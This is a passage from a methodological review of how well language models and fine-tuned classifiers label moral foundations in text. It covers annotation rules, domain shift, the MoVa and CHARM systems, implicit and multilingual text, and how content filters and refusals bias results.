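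Generous labelling of this sort leads to low precision when a foundation is rare. Claude Sonnet 4's result for sanctity on Reddit is among the best in the paper, with a false negative rate of 7.9%, a false positive rate of 9.5% and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If 50 of 1,000 comments expressed sanctity, the model would find 46 of them and wrongly flag 90 others, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong (a precision of 0.34). An average annotator, with a false negative rate of 55.4% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, would find 22 and wrongly flag 35, for a precision of 0.39. If only 20 of the comments expressed sanctity, the model's precision would drop to 0.17.

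On these corpora, the models of 2025 gave more labels than individual annotators and found many texts that a single annotator would have missed. The claim that the models recognise moral foundations better than people do needs a test in which the correct answers don't depend on the models' own labels.

### Choosing a rule

The any-annotator rule suits searches where missing a text is worse than wrongly flagging one, such as when a researcher wants candidates to read by hand. It also makes sense if annotators overlook a foundation more often than they see one that is not there, which is why Nguyen and colleagues chose it for Mformer. It is a bad way to estimate how common a foundation is, because the estimate depends on how many people labelled each text.

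For that purpose the majority rule is better, as long as the annotators resemble the readers the researcher cares about. The Twitter annotators were mostly liberal students who gave sanctity little weight, so a majority of them may outvote the one person who noticed it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of ethical judgements by people and language models, rightly uses the majority label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth.

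The Dawid-Skene model works best when annotators differ in how careful they are, each has labelled many texts, and their assignments overlap. Crowd work often meets the first condition. But the model treats every difference between annotators as a difference in accuracy. If a religious annotator sees degradation in a tweet and a secular one doesn't, it counts one of them as probably wrong. When the research is about such differences, it is better to keep each person's labels and predict them separately, as *Learning Moral Diversity* does. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for all the annotators into one label per tweet, the version of their model that best predicted individuals did substantially worse than ordinary BERT.

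Researchers comparing models can score the same answers under both the any-annotator rule and the majority rule without querying the models again. If a model leads under only one rule, its lead is probably due to the labels rather than its ability.

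## Prompting and fine-tuning on unfamiliar text

A researcher who wants to study parliamentary speeches or advice columns seldom has labelled examples, and so must choose between a classifier trained on another kind of text and a general model that works from a prompt. MoralBERT lost its lead over GPT-4 on Facebook posts, and DeBERTa lost most of its lead over Claude when transferred between Twitter and Reddit, but those are all social media. Two teams, Chen and colleagues and Fu and Rizoiu, also tested both approaches on text very different from tweets, and each recommended the approach it had built.

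### What changes between collections

In machine learning, a domain shift is a change in the kind of text between training and testing. The table compares the Twitter corpus with four collections that both teams used only for testing. The last three columns give the share of texts that express the foundation.

| Collection | Texts | Average length | Care | Loyalty | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
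| Twitter corpus | 34,987 tweets | 19 words | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 29,239 rules of thumb | about 10 words | 44% | 18% | 7% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 11,375 rules of thumb | about 10 words | 51% | 19% | 11% |
| Debate arguments | 320 arguments | 70 words | 42% | 8% | 20% |
| Vignettes | 132 descriptions | 17 words | 28% | 14% | 15% |

A rule of thumb is a one-line statement about how to behave, such as "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships." It lacks the hashtags, insults and mentions of news events that a classifier trained on tweets relies heavily on. An argument may contain too much other text, with its moral point in only one clause out of five.

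The frequencies matter because a classifier learns how common each foundation is. Suppose its scores on tweets are accurate probabilities, and the foundation shows up in the wording in the same way everywhere. If the foundation's share changes from π₁ to π₂, the correct odds on the new text are

new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

Loyalty appears in 31% of tweets but only 8% of arguments, so a score of 0.5 on an argument means about a 16% chance that it expresses loyalty. A researcher who keeps the old cut-off will get far too many loyalty labels, which affects F1 but not AUC.

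Labelling methods also differ between datasets. A tweet in Mformer's training data counts as loyalty if any one of several students marked it that way. Two experts labelled the arguments, crowd workers labelled the rules of thumb, and about 30 people rated each vignette, with at least 60% agreeing. A classifier that has learned to label exactly as the students did will still be marked wrong on some of these texts.

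### Moving between topics on Twitter

Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, isolated the effect of topic. They fine-tuned BERT on six of the seven subjects in the Twitter corpus and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each subject. The labels were the ten virtues and vices plus "nonmoral", assigned by majority vote. The last column leaves out two subjects, the Baltimore protests and the hateful messages, because they contain too few examples of some labels (the hateful messages include four fairness tweets, for instance).

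| Training data | Weighted F1 | Unweighted F1 | Unweighted F1, five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six other subjects | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| The new subject only | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| The six others, then the new subject | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| None (always "nonmoral") | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Training on moral language in other subjects helps a model label text on a new one, especially with the rarer labels. It also reduces how much of the new text people have to label. After training on the other six subjects, BERT needed only a tenth of the new subject's tweets, roughly 500, to match a model trained from scratch on nine tenths of them.

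Variety in the training data was important. BERT trained on one subject and tested on the other six had an unweighted F1 of 0.31, compared with 0.66 for a model trained on those six. The single-subject model's most common error was to label a moral tweet nonmoral. Further training on a new subject also lowered BERT's F1 on the old ones from 0.66 to 0.55, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

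Disagreement among annotators doesn't explain why BERT did worse on new subjects. When BERT had trained on the subject itself, at least one annotator agreed with its label in about 80% of its errors. When it had trained only on the other six subjects, that figure fell to 60%, so the share of errors where no annotator agreed with BERT doubled. Changing only the subject was also an easy test, since every text was a tweet and one team of students had labelled them all from the same guide.

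### Words that change their moral weight

A follow-up, *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023), examined which words the classifiers relied on. Its method, Tomea, uses SHAP to estimate how much each word raises or lowers a prediction. SHAP compares the model's output with and without the word, in many combinations with the other words. Tomea then adds up the word's effects over all the tweets on a subject to get its weight for each virtue and vice on that subject.

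Some words indicate the same moral concern in different sets of tweets. "Equality" had a high weight for fairness in both the All Lives Matter tweets (21.9) and the Black Lives Matter tweets (27.7). But "treason" had a weight of 24.6 for betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets and only 2.6 in the All Lives Matter tweets. For subversion, the words with high weights were "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets, and "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter tweets, where people often approved of subversion.

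These are illustrations more than measurements, because some of the weights are based on very few tweets. "Embarrassing" had a weight of 27.2 for degradation in the Baltimore tweets and about zero in the Hurricane Sandy tweets. Liscio and colleagues attribute this gap to the difference in subject, but the Baltimore set has only 28 degradation tweets, so a few uses of the word could have produced the high weight.

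Tomea also measures how far apart two subjects are by comparing the weights of the words they share. Across all pairs of subjects, this distance had a correlation of −0.79 with F1 when a model trained on one subject was tested on the other. This may overstate how well the distance predicts whether a classifier will transfer to a new subject, for two reasons. Each model had trained on the other six subjects before specialising in its own, so the test subjects weren't new to it, and the scores partly measure how much it had forgotten. The Baltimore and hateful tweets, both distant and hard to classify, also account for much of the correlation. Without them, and with the two directions of each pair averaged, it weakens to about −0.43 over ten pairs.

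Several teams have tried to correct for such shifts during training. In *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022) give some training examples more weight than others, and report gains of up to 12.1% across the seven subjects and up to 5.26% on new tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. ME2-BERT (Zangari et al., 2025) uses the events and emotions in a text as additional signals. Fu and Rizoiu describe both ME2-BERT and Guo and colleagues' domain-adversarial system as attempts to improve transfer, but they did not test CHARM against either.

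### MoVa: one prompt for all the foundations

*MoVa* covers 16 datasets and four theories of morals or values. Nine of the datasets, eight labelled collections and a questionnaire, use moral foundations theory. The other seven use Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, the theory of morality as cooperation, or Bernard Gert's ten common moral rules.

Chen and colleagues developed their prompt on the Twitter, Reddit and news corpora, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. They mainly compared asking about each foundation in a separate request, as Rathje and colleagues had, with asking about all five in one. They report that on Reddit the joint prompt raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. An appendix gives different scores for the separate prompts, 0.17 for authority and 0.26 for sanctity. The 0.14 matches the score that Rathje and colleagues reported for GPT-4 Turbo,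 so the main text may have mixed up the two baselines. With the appendix's figures, the gain is larger for authority and half as large for sanctity.

Most other changes to the prompt made little difference. Adding definitions of the foundations, labelled examples or lists of relevant words did not significantly improve performance. Asking the model to give reasons first made its performance significantly worse. Reordering the foundations or rewording the instructions changed AUC by about 0.01.

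Chen and colleagues suspected that the joint prompt works because foundations tend to occur together, so that the answer for one helps with the next. To test this they borrowed the idea of a classifier chain, in which each prediction can use the earlier ones:

ŷₖ = hₖ(x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ₋₁)

Here x is the text, ŷₖ is the predicted label for foundation k, and hₖ is that foundation's classifier. In their version, GPT-4o-mini still got a separate request for each foundation, but each request included the joint prompt's answers for the other four. The table gives F1 on Reddit, averaged over three orders of the foundations.

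| Foundation | Separate prompts | Separate prompts plus the other four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Sanctity | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The extra answers clearly help, by about as much as the joint prompt does, but it is less clear that they help for the reason Chen and colleagues give. The foundations do occur together more often than chance, but the correlations between them are only 0.12 to 0.24, so a yes for care is weak evidence about loyalty. The four answers also show whether the joint prompt found any moral content in the comment, which may be why they help. Supplying random answers, or only the fact that a text is moral, would help to separate these explanations.

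The joint prompt also describes the text as "morality-related" and asks which foundations it "involves", while the separate prompts ask whether the text "expresses" a foundation. The joint wording could make the model more likely to say yes. That can't fully explain the joint prompt's higher F1, because its AUCs were also significantly higher, and a general tendency to say yes doesn't affect AUC. But the rewording test kept the phrase "morality-related", so we don't know how much of the gain in F1 comes from it. The phrase is also false for many of the texts a social scientist would want to label.

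### Fine-tuning the same model

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 50, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 examples from the three main corpora and tested each version on the four unfamiliar collections. This is the paper's most informative comparison because the model and prompt stay the same.

Fine-tuning on 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse than prompting alone, especially on loyalty and sanctity. The loss on the training examples had reached zero, so the model had in effect memorised them. With 3,000 examples, the model improved on care, fairness and authority but was still worse on loyalty and sanctity. With 30,000, it improved on most foundations and beat Mformer in 17 of 20 comparisons (five foundations in four collections). Plain prompting still had the highest AUC in 12 of the 20.

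Prompting beat Mformer on every foundation in the vignettes and both sets of rules of thumb. The methods scored nearly the same on the arguments, with Mformer slightly ahead on loyalty (0.85 against 0.83) and sanctity (0.83 against 0.82). The task in a fifth collection, ValEval, is to decide whether a text supports a foundation, opposes it or has nothing to do with it. The *MoVa* prompt was the most accurate of four methods on ValEval's unfamiliar texts, but its accuracy was only 0.60.

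The prompt works well only with a capable model. On Reddit, GPT-4o-mini had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.84, while Llama 3.1 70B had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.73 with the same prompt. A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.60 or lower, partly because it often answered in paragraphs instead of the ones and zeros it was asked for.

### Liberty and other theories

A researcher can extend a prompt to a sixth foundation by adding its name to the list. Chen and colleagues tested this with liberty and found an F1 on the vignettes of 0.97 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.87 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o-mini made a single error, so its F1 implies that the set has fewer than about 20 liberty vignettes.

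The Moral Integrity Corpus is a harder test, with many more texts and ordinary crowdsourced labels. About 19% of its rules concern liberty, so a program that randomly labelled rules as liberty at that rate would have an F1 of 0.19. Both prompted models did much better than that, better than individual human annotators, and about as well as BERT and ALBERT models fine-tuned on the corpus. At least one of GPT-4o-mini's "errors" looks like a missing label. The model marked a rule about being free to choose one's relationships as liberty, but the annotators hadn't.

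Preniqi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, when their liberty classifier beat GPT-4 on familiar text but lost to it on Facebook posts. The main advantage of prompting for a new foundation is therefore that it needs no training labels. A small classifier can do about as well if it has good labels for the kind of text it will classify.

The same prompt also worked with other theories once the category names were changed. On the American subset of arguments labelled for Schwartz's values, it had an F1 of 0.44, higher than a BERT model trained on American arguments. Adding definitions to the prompt improved its results on ethnographic texts labelled for seven kinds of cooperation, such as reciprocity and deference, although definitions had not helped with the moral foundations. One of Chen and colleagues' explanations is that models were trained on less text about morality as cooperation.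 If so, their apparent skill at recognising moral foundations comes partly from familiarity with a well-known theory.

### CHARM

Fu and Rizoiu tried to get the same flexibility from fine-tuning by training their classifier, CHARM, on more than labels. The two training stages together took about an hour on two graphics processors.

In the first stage, Llama 3.1 learns the five foundations from 30% of the main training texts plus the multilingual tweets. The training uses LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here 0.56% of the total. Fu and Rizoiu chose the 30% to match the mix of labels in the multilingual tweets, and the resulting sample is richer in moral content than the full corpora.

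In the second stage, the language model stays fixed and the added parts train on the multilingual tweets alone, which also have labels for hate speech. A text then passes through these steps:

1. A selector estimates, for each token, the chance that an annotator would have marked it as a reason for a label. CHARM blends these estimates with the model's ordinary attention weights, a = (1 − α)·a(base) + α·a(reasons), where training sets α. It uses the blend to average the token representations into one vector, u.
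2. A separate dictionary program scores the text for the seven kinds of cooperation. CHARM turns the scores into seven vectors, and ten learned queries, one for each virtue and vice, pick out the relevant ones. It merges the result with u.
3. A small classifier estimates the probability that the text is hate speech. From that probability CHARM computes a scale γ and a shift β, and changes each number in the vector to u(1 + γ) + β.
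4. A last layer converts the vector into ten probabilities, one for each virtue and vice.

Step 2 means that CHARM still relies partly on counting words, although in a dictionary made for a different theory.

The table gives AUC and then F1 on the unfamiliar collections. Fu and Rizoiu took most of the other systems' AUCs from Chen and colleagues, but reran the models to get F1.

| Model | Arguments | Social Chemistry | Moral Integrity | Vignettes |
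|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.87 / 0.54 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.89 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, *MoVa* prompt | 0.87 / 0.49 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.96 / 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 30,000 | 0.85 / – | 0.73 / – | 0.73 / – | 0.92 / – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, plain prompt | 0.72 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.42 | 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.88 / 0.79 |
| Mformer | 0.86 / 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.52 |

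CHARM beats Mformer on all four collections, by 0.03 to 0.15 in F1. CHARM and GPT-4o-mini with the *MoVa* prompt score about the same, with average F1 of 0.54 and 0.55 over the four collections. CHARM's lead over GPT-4o-mini on the arguments is smaller than the uncertainty in CHARM's own score. When Fu and Rizoiu repeated the test on five different splits, CHARM's F1 on the arguments averaged 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.08. On the vignettes it averaged 0.54, well below the 0.67 in the table.

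CHARM has a large advantage over prompting on the main corpora. Its AUC was 0.87 on Twitter, 0.91 on Reddit and 0.83 on news. The *MoVa* prompt scored 0.77, 0.80 and 0.68, and Mformer scored 0.89, 0.84 and 0.72. Some of CHARM's advantage may come from having trained on some of its test texts. Mformer's data has a separate split for each foundation, so a text in the training set for authority can be in the test set for sanctity. Chen and colleagues noticed this and removed such texts before fine-tuning. Fu and Rizoiu used the same splits and don't mention removing them.

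The paper gives the in-domain improvement in AUC as 15.3% in one place and 29.5% in another. Both figures match improvements over Mformer, the first on the news corpus (0.83 against 0.72) and the second on the multilingual tweets (0.79 against 0.61), which Mformer had not been trained on.

### Which parts of CHARM help

Fu and Rizoiu removed the added parts one at a time and then all together. The cells again give AUC and F1.

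| Version | Arguments | Social Chemistry | Moral Integrity | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.87 / 0.54 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.89 / 0.67 |
| Without cooperation scores | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 0.50 |
| Without annotators' reasons | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.73 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.60 |
| Without hate speech | 0.84 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.44 | 0.71 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.65 |
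| Without all three | 0.78 / 0.45 | 0.69 / 0.30 | 0.68 / 0.43 | 0.82 / 0.47 |

The cooperation scores matter most for F1, though they also improve AUC for the arguments and vignettes. On both sets of rules of thumb, AUC is higher without them. Fu and Rizoiu write that the scores help most on these two sets, but this is inconsistent with their own AUCs. On these sets, the scores seem to move more texts to the correct side of the cut-off while making the ranking slightly worse.

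The annotators' reasons add little to CHARM's scores, but they make the system easier to check. With the reasons, the words CHARM relied on overlapped much more with the words people had marked (0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 without them).

The choice of training text mattered more than any of these parts. When Fu and Rizoiu left out the Reddit comments, average AUC over all their test collections fell from 0.83 to 0.63, and on the vignettes it fell to 0.53, close to chance. Thousands of labelled tweets and news sentences remained, so a drop of that size is hard to explain by the loss of data alone. The result suggests that the system is fragile and needs to be tested again if it is retrained on other data.

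### Could the models have seen the answers?

The vignettes have been public since 2015, along with the foundation each one violates. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024 and were trained on huge amounts of web text. That text may well have included the vignettes and the intended answers, a problem known as contamination. If so, the models' scores partly measure memory.

Qwen's results are somewhat suspicious. Its F1 is within 0.04 of Mformer's on the arguments and the two sets of rules of thumb, but on the vignettes it is 0.79, which is 0.27 higher than Mformer's and well above every other system's. The vignettes are easy, but that should help Mformer too. Fu and Rizoiu suggest that prompted models are better with abstract social norms, whereas classifiers learn from concrete opinions. But the rules of thumb are more abstract than the vignettes, and Qwen has no lead on them.

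The result may have an explanation other than memorisation. A vignette describes what somebody did without judging it, while most tweets and comments in the training data contain the writer's opinion. A general model may be better at recognising that a cheerleader who boos her own team is disloyal when nobody in the text complains about it. Fu and Rizoiu ran no test that could distinguish the two explanations. One such test would use new vignettes that people write after the model's training cutoff. Another would give the model the first half of each published vignette and check whether it can complete the rest word for word.

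Even without the five vignette comparisons, prompting was best in at least 7 of the remaining 15, against three rivals, so the case for it doesn't depend on the vignettes. Contamination is a bigger concern for the liberty result, because the near-perfect score comes from the vignettes. The rules of thumb and the arguments have been public for years, along with their labels, so contamination could affect them too. The modest scores on them suggest that any effect is small.

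### Choosing an approach

Without labelled examples of the new text, the joint prompt is the sensible starting point. It performed as well as the best fine-tuned system on unfamiliar collections, needs no training, and is the only one of these methods that can immediately handle liberty or another theory. These results come from a small 2024 model. A stronger model may do better, but neither team tested one from 2026.

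Fu and Rizoiu overstate the cost argument for fine-tuning. They put the price of the *MoVa* prompt at about $0.066 per 1,000 input tokens, following a table by Chen and colleagues. But Chen and colleagues also list the provider's prices per million tokens, and at those prices 1,000 tokens cost a small fraction of a cent. The $0.066 figure makes sense only as the price of 1,000 texts, so labelling a million rules of thumb would cost about $66. An open-weight system like CHARM is still preferable when the texts are confidential or when other researchers must be able to reproduce the labels years later.

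A few hundred labelled examples help only if they come from the new text. GPT-4o-mini got worse after training on 300 examples from the old corpora, whereas about 500 tweets on the new subject were enough for BERT to perform well once it had been trained on other subjects. Before training on such a set, it is worth using part of it to score the joint prompt and choose a cut-off for each foundation, since the foundations' frequencies will probably differ from those in any published corpus. With several thousand labelled texts from the same source, a fine-tuned classifier is likely to outperform prompting, especially on loyalty, authority and sanctity.

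## Implicit, ironic and non-English text

The tests so far used English, and many of their texts, such as the rules of thumb, state the moral point outright. People often leave it out. A sports fan could write:

> I'm loyal to this team, and walking out on it after a defeat would be a betrayal.

Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *MFTCXplain*, gave their annotators a version of this appeal that contains neither "loyal" nor "betrayal". The fan promises to support the team forever and adds, "10-0 or 0-10, nothing changes for me". Even a program that counts words would label the explicit version correctly. To label the implicit one, a reader has to work out that 0-10 is a crushing defeat, that such a defeat gives fans a reason to leave, and that refusing to leave is loyalty. Writers leave out these steps because they expect readers to fill them in.

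*Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this extra work "pragmatic inference load". The load is high when a text has no words with a conventionally negative meaning. In the paper's example, someone slips the instruction "giving positive reviews only" into the academic review process. None of those words is negative, so a reader must know what reviews are for to recognise the cheating.

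People may leave some foundations unstated more often than others. The MFTCXplain coding guide cites earlier research that compared people's Facebook posts with their answers to a moral questionnaire. People who placed more value on care, fairness or sanctity used more of the dictionary words for that foundation, but this wasn't true of loyalty or authority. People who value loyalty may mostly express it in other words, which could be one reason models recognise it poorly, though this wouldn't explain why they also recognise sanctity poorly.

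### Unstated demands in German texts

*The Moralization Corpus*, released in December 2025, contains 11,503 short German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, newspapers and Wikipedia discussions. A passage counts as moralising if it uses a moral value to support a demand, even an implicit one. For example, when a writer points out that women still earn less than men although the constitution guarantees equality, the annotators wrote out the implied demand for equal pay. A passage that only reports on research into child poverty doesn't count.

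The researchers tested five models with seven prompts each. The table gives macro F1, which weights the two answers equally.

| Model | Basic prompt | Best of seven prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command A | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A program that always answered "no" would score about 0.41. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored lower with the basic prompt because it labelled about nine in ten passages as moralising. A detailed definition of the task raised every model's score by more than the gap between the best and worst models in the last column.

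These scores were probably calculated with outdated labels. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 31% of the test passages were moralising, but the paper reports about 45% for the final test set. The difference seems to come from a later step in which experts rechecked the passages labelled neutral and found 278 more moralising ones. If so, the models were marked wrong for flagging some passages that the experts later judged to be moralising.

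The researchers pooled the errors that the five models made on 150 passages across the seven prompts. The models missed a moralising passage 85 times. In 51 of these cases they failed to recognise the demand, which was implicit in 43 of the 51. Many of those passages described a bad state of affairs without calling for change. Only 47% of the demands in the whole corpus are implicit, so implicit demands do seem harder to recognise. But one passage can be counted up to 35 times, once for each combination of model and prompt, so the 43 cases may come from only a few texts.

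The models also missed passages much less often than they wrongly flagged them. They wrongly flagged a passage 729 times, sometimes because it used moral vocabulary neutrally, as in a history book's account of wartime massacres. Many of the other wrongly flagged passages were borderline. The models could also usually put an unstated demand into words. Two annotators rated the demands that the models wrote out for 73 moralising passages at an average of 4.27 out of 5, with no notable difference between implicit and explicit demands.

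The researchers list irony, figurative language and negated demands, which state that a moral action isn't required (such as "no need to make amends"), as further causes of missed passages. Models also missed arguments that stated a value in one sentence and the demand it supported in another. These observations come from reading the errors, and the paper doesn't report how many errors each cause produced.

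Irony may matter less for recognising foundations than for recognising moralising. Suppose someone writes, "How thoughtful of the council to close the shelter in January." A model that takes this literally will label it as care, though the writer means harm. Most tests merge the two poles of each foundation, so the answer would still count as correct. The mistake would matter in a test with ten labels, one for each pole, or in a study of whom people praise and blame.

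The models did much worse when they had to mark each moral phrase and name its foundation. F1 was at most 0.22, even with half credit for partly overlapping phrases. The low scores are partly due to the scoring method, because a model could understand a passage and still mark different words from the annotators. The annotators also marked only the values they considered relevant to the demand.

### Tweets in four languages

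MFTCXplain tests whether models can recognise hate speech, label its moral content and point to the words that justify each label. Trager and colleagues took 3,000 tweets from existing hate speech collections: 1,067 in Portuguese, 704 in English, 621 in Italian and 608 in Persian. Annotators gave each moral tweet up to three of the ten virtues and vices and highlighted the words that supported each label. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and, according to the description of the experiment, GPT-4o mini, which appears as GPT-4o in the results.

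These are the zero-shot results. The evidence score is the number of words that both the model and the annotator marked, divided by the number that either marked.

| Language | Llama: hate speech F1 | Llama: moral F1 | Llama: evidence | GPT: hate speech F1 | GPT: moral F1 | GPT: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Italian | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
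| Persian | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Portuguese | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Labelled examples and step-by-step prompts didn't reliably help. The highest moral score with any prompt was 0.44, for GPT-4o mini in Italian. The abstract reports that all the moral scores were below 0.35, but this is true only of the other three languages.

The gap between the scores for hate speech and moral labels is real but smaller than it looks. About half the tweets are hate speech, so guessing yes or no would score around 0.5, far higher than guessing among ten virtues and vices. However, Trager and colleagues scored the moral labels leniently, counting a prediction as correct if it matched any of the labels the annotator had chosen.

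The paper attributes the weaker results in Persian and Portuguese to how poorly these languages are represented in the models' training. The moral scores don't fit that explanation well, because with all three kinds of prompt, Llama scored higher in Persian than in English and GPT-4o mini scored higher in Portuguese than in English.

Comparisons between these languages are weak because the annotators and subjects differ. One person labelled all the English tweets, another the Italian and another the Persian, and only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators. Many of the Italian tweets are about immigration or politics, while the Portuguese ones date from the resignation of a minister in Jair Bolsonaro's government. GPT-4o mini's high score in Italian may just mean that its labels happened to match those of the one Italian graduate student who annotated the tweets.

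The evidence scores also depend on how they are calculated. GPT-4o mini's step-by-step answers in Portuguese scored only 0.10 on the measure in the table, a result Trager and colleagues call a severe misalignment. The same answers scored 0.44 when each was compared with whichever of the annotators' highlights it matched best. The two Portuguese annotators' own highlights overlapped by about 0.6, after a round of discussion that raised their agreement. The models also highlighted much longer stretches of text than people did, which lowers the overlap even when they find the right phrase.

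A classifier trained on these tweets can work on new text in one of the same languages. On Brazilian Instagram comments, Fu and Rizoiu's CHARM had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the *MoVa* prompt.

### Misreading the language or disagreeing about morality

A model can get a low score in another language because it misinterprets the text, or because it gets the meaning right but labels the moral concerns differently from local readers. More training text in that language might fix the misinterpretation, but it wouldn't settle whose labels are correct.

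Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, tested the effect of language while changing little else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated nearly 52,000 posts from the Twitter and Reddit corpora into Polish, and every post kept the label given to its English original. Skórski then trained the same simple classifier separately on each version. AUC was lower in Polish by 0.001 (sanctity on Reddit) to 0.019 (authority on Twitter). The largest drop on any one subject was 0.047, for authority in the All Lives Matter tweets.

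Most of the moral cues therefore survived translation, although the tone sometimes changed. In one Reddit post, the neutral "sleeping with her" became a much cruder Polish expression, which could make the act sound more degrading than the writer intended.

Skórski attributes the larger loss for authority to cultural differences in how Polish speakers express it. The experiment can't show this, because the posts and labels all came from the English corpora and no Polish reader judged which foundations the posts expressed. A more likely cause is the translation or the multilingual encoder, which may handle Polish worse than English.

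Cheng and Hale (2026), in *Beyond English*, started from Chinese text instead and were more pessimistic about translation. Their material included 1,453 moral scenarios written by native speakers and about 7,000 sentences from Chinese news sites. They found that translating these into English and applying tools such as Mformer often lost cultural information, but still worked better than a Chinese moral dictionary. Llama 3.1, fine-tuned mainly on the English corpora, did best overall, but its performance was uneven across the foundations and it tended to overlook distinctively Chinese values.

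The two studies are compatible because they use different kinds of text. An American tweet translated into Polish still expresses an American's moral concerns, and its label comes from English-speaking annotators. A scenario written by a Chinese author can express a concern that is absent from the English training data.

Cheng and Hale's labels also show how hard it is to separate language from moral outlook. The news sentences originally carried labels for China's official "core socialist values", which include patriotism, dedication and the rule of law. Five native speakers converted these into the five foundations by majority vote. Dedication doesn't clearly belong to any one foundation, so some of a model's errors may be reasonable disagreements with that conversion. The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted as correct if any one of its labels matched. Every test text expressed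 a foundation, so a program that always gave all five labels would have scored perfectly.

Translation is also a problem for word lists. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes a translation of the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary into five languages. The researchers checked it by translating each word back into English, and average similarity ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic.

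Tools can disagree even when language isn't the problem. *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos* (Stecker and Hopp, 2025) applied several off-the-shelf tools, including the main dictionaries, to 810 manifestos from 29 countries. The manifestos were in English, Spanish, German and Dutch, and all had English versions. Scores differed markedly between tools. When Stecker and Hopp repeated an earlier study of the relationship between party ideology and moral language, the choice of tool could reverse the direction of the result. Someone who found such a reversal between Dutch and English manifestos might easily mistake it for a cultural difference.

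*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral judgement, usefully varies the language of the text separately from the language in which the model reasons. It estimates that the effects of translation were less than a sixtieth the size of the differences between conditions.

To test recognition, the translated tweets still need a second set of human labels, which Polish speakers could provide for a sample without seeing the original labels. If a model labelled the English and Polish versions differently, the cause would be language. If it gave both versions the same labels and the Polish readers disagreed, the cause would more likely be a difference over what counts as loyalty or sanctity.

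### Texts that a filter blocks

Some texts go unlabelled because companies that host models often screen requests for hateful, violent or sexual content before they reach the model. In tests for *Beyond Human Judgment*, Microsoft's Azure service rejected about 10% of the tweets. For the models in the paper's main results, filtering affected less than 1% of the texts.

One blocked tweet used racist language about protesters, called their campaign terror and demanded that they be jailed without bail. A researcher studying appeals to law and order would still need it in the data.

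Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 1,000 tweets. Degradation appears in 60 of the blocked tweets and in 180 of the other 900, so the true share is 24%. A researcher who drops the blocked tweets will report 20%, even if the model makes no mistakes on the rest. If the software records each blocked tweet as expressing no moral foundation, the reported share falls to 18% and the model's false negative rate is 25%, entirely because of the filter.

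The bias could also go the other way, depending on how much moral content the blocked texts have. In MFTCXplain, tweets labelled as hate speech nearly always had a moral label, most often harm, degradation or betrayal, but in the Twitter corpus most hateful and offensive tweets have none. Dropping tweets like the latter would make moral content look more common than it is in the whole collection.

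Refusals are easy to overlook because they come in several forms. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-5 sometimes returned an error code and sometimes a sentence, while GPT-4.1 always replied in ordinary language. Detecting DeepSeek's refusals required a separate list of Chinese phrases. A program that only looks for a 1 in the reply could record any of these refusals as a "no".

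*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit social media posts, used another model to detect refusals, and removed the refused posts from the analysis. This keeps refusals from being counted as answers, but it also leaves fewer offensive posts in the data. Researchers comparing models on moral foundations should score them all on the texts that every model answered, and report how many texts each model refused and on which subjects. They can also run an open-weight model on their own computers to avoid the host's filter, although the model itself may still refuse.

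## Does general pretraining leave models weak at moral distinctions?

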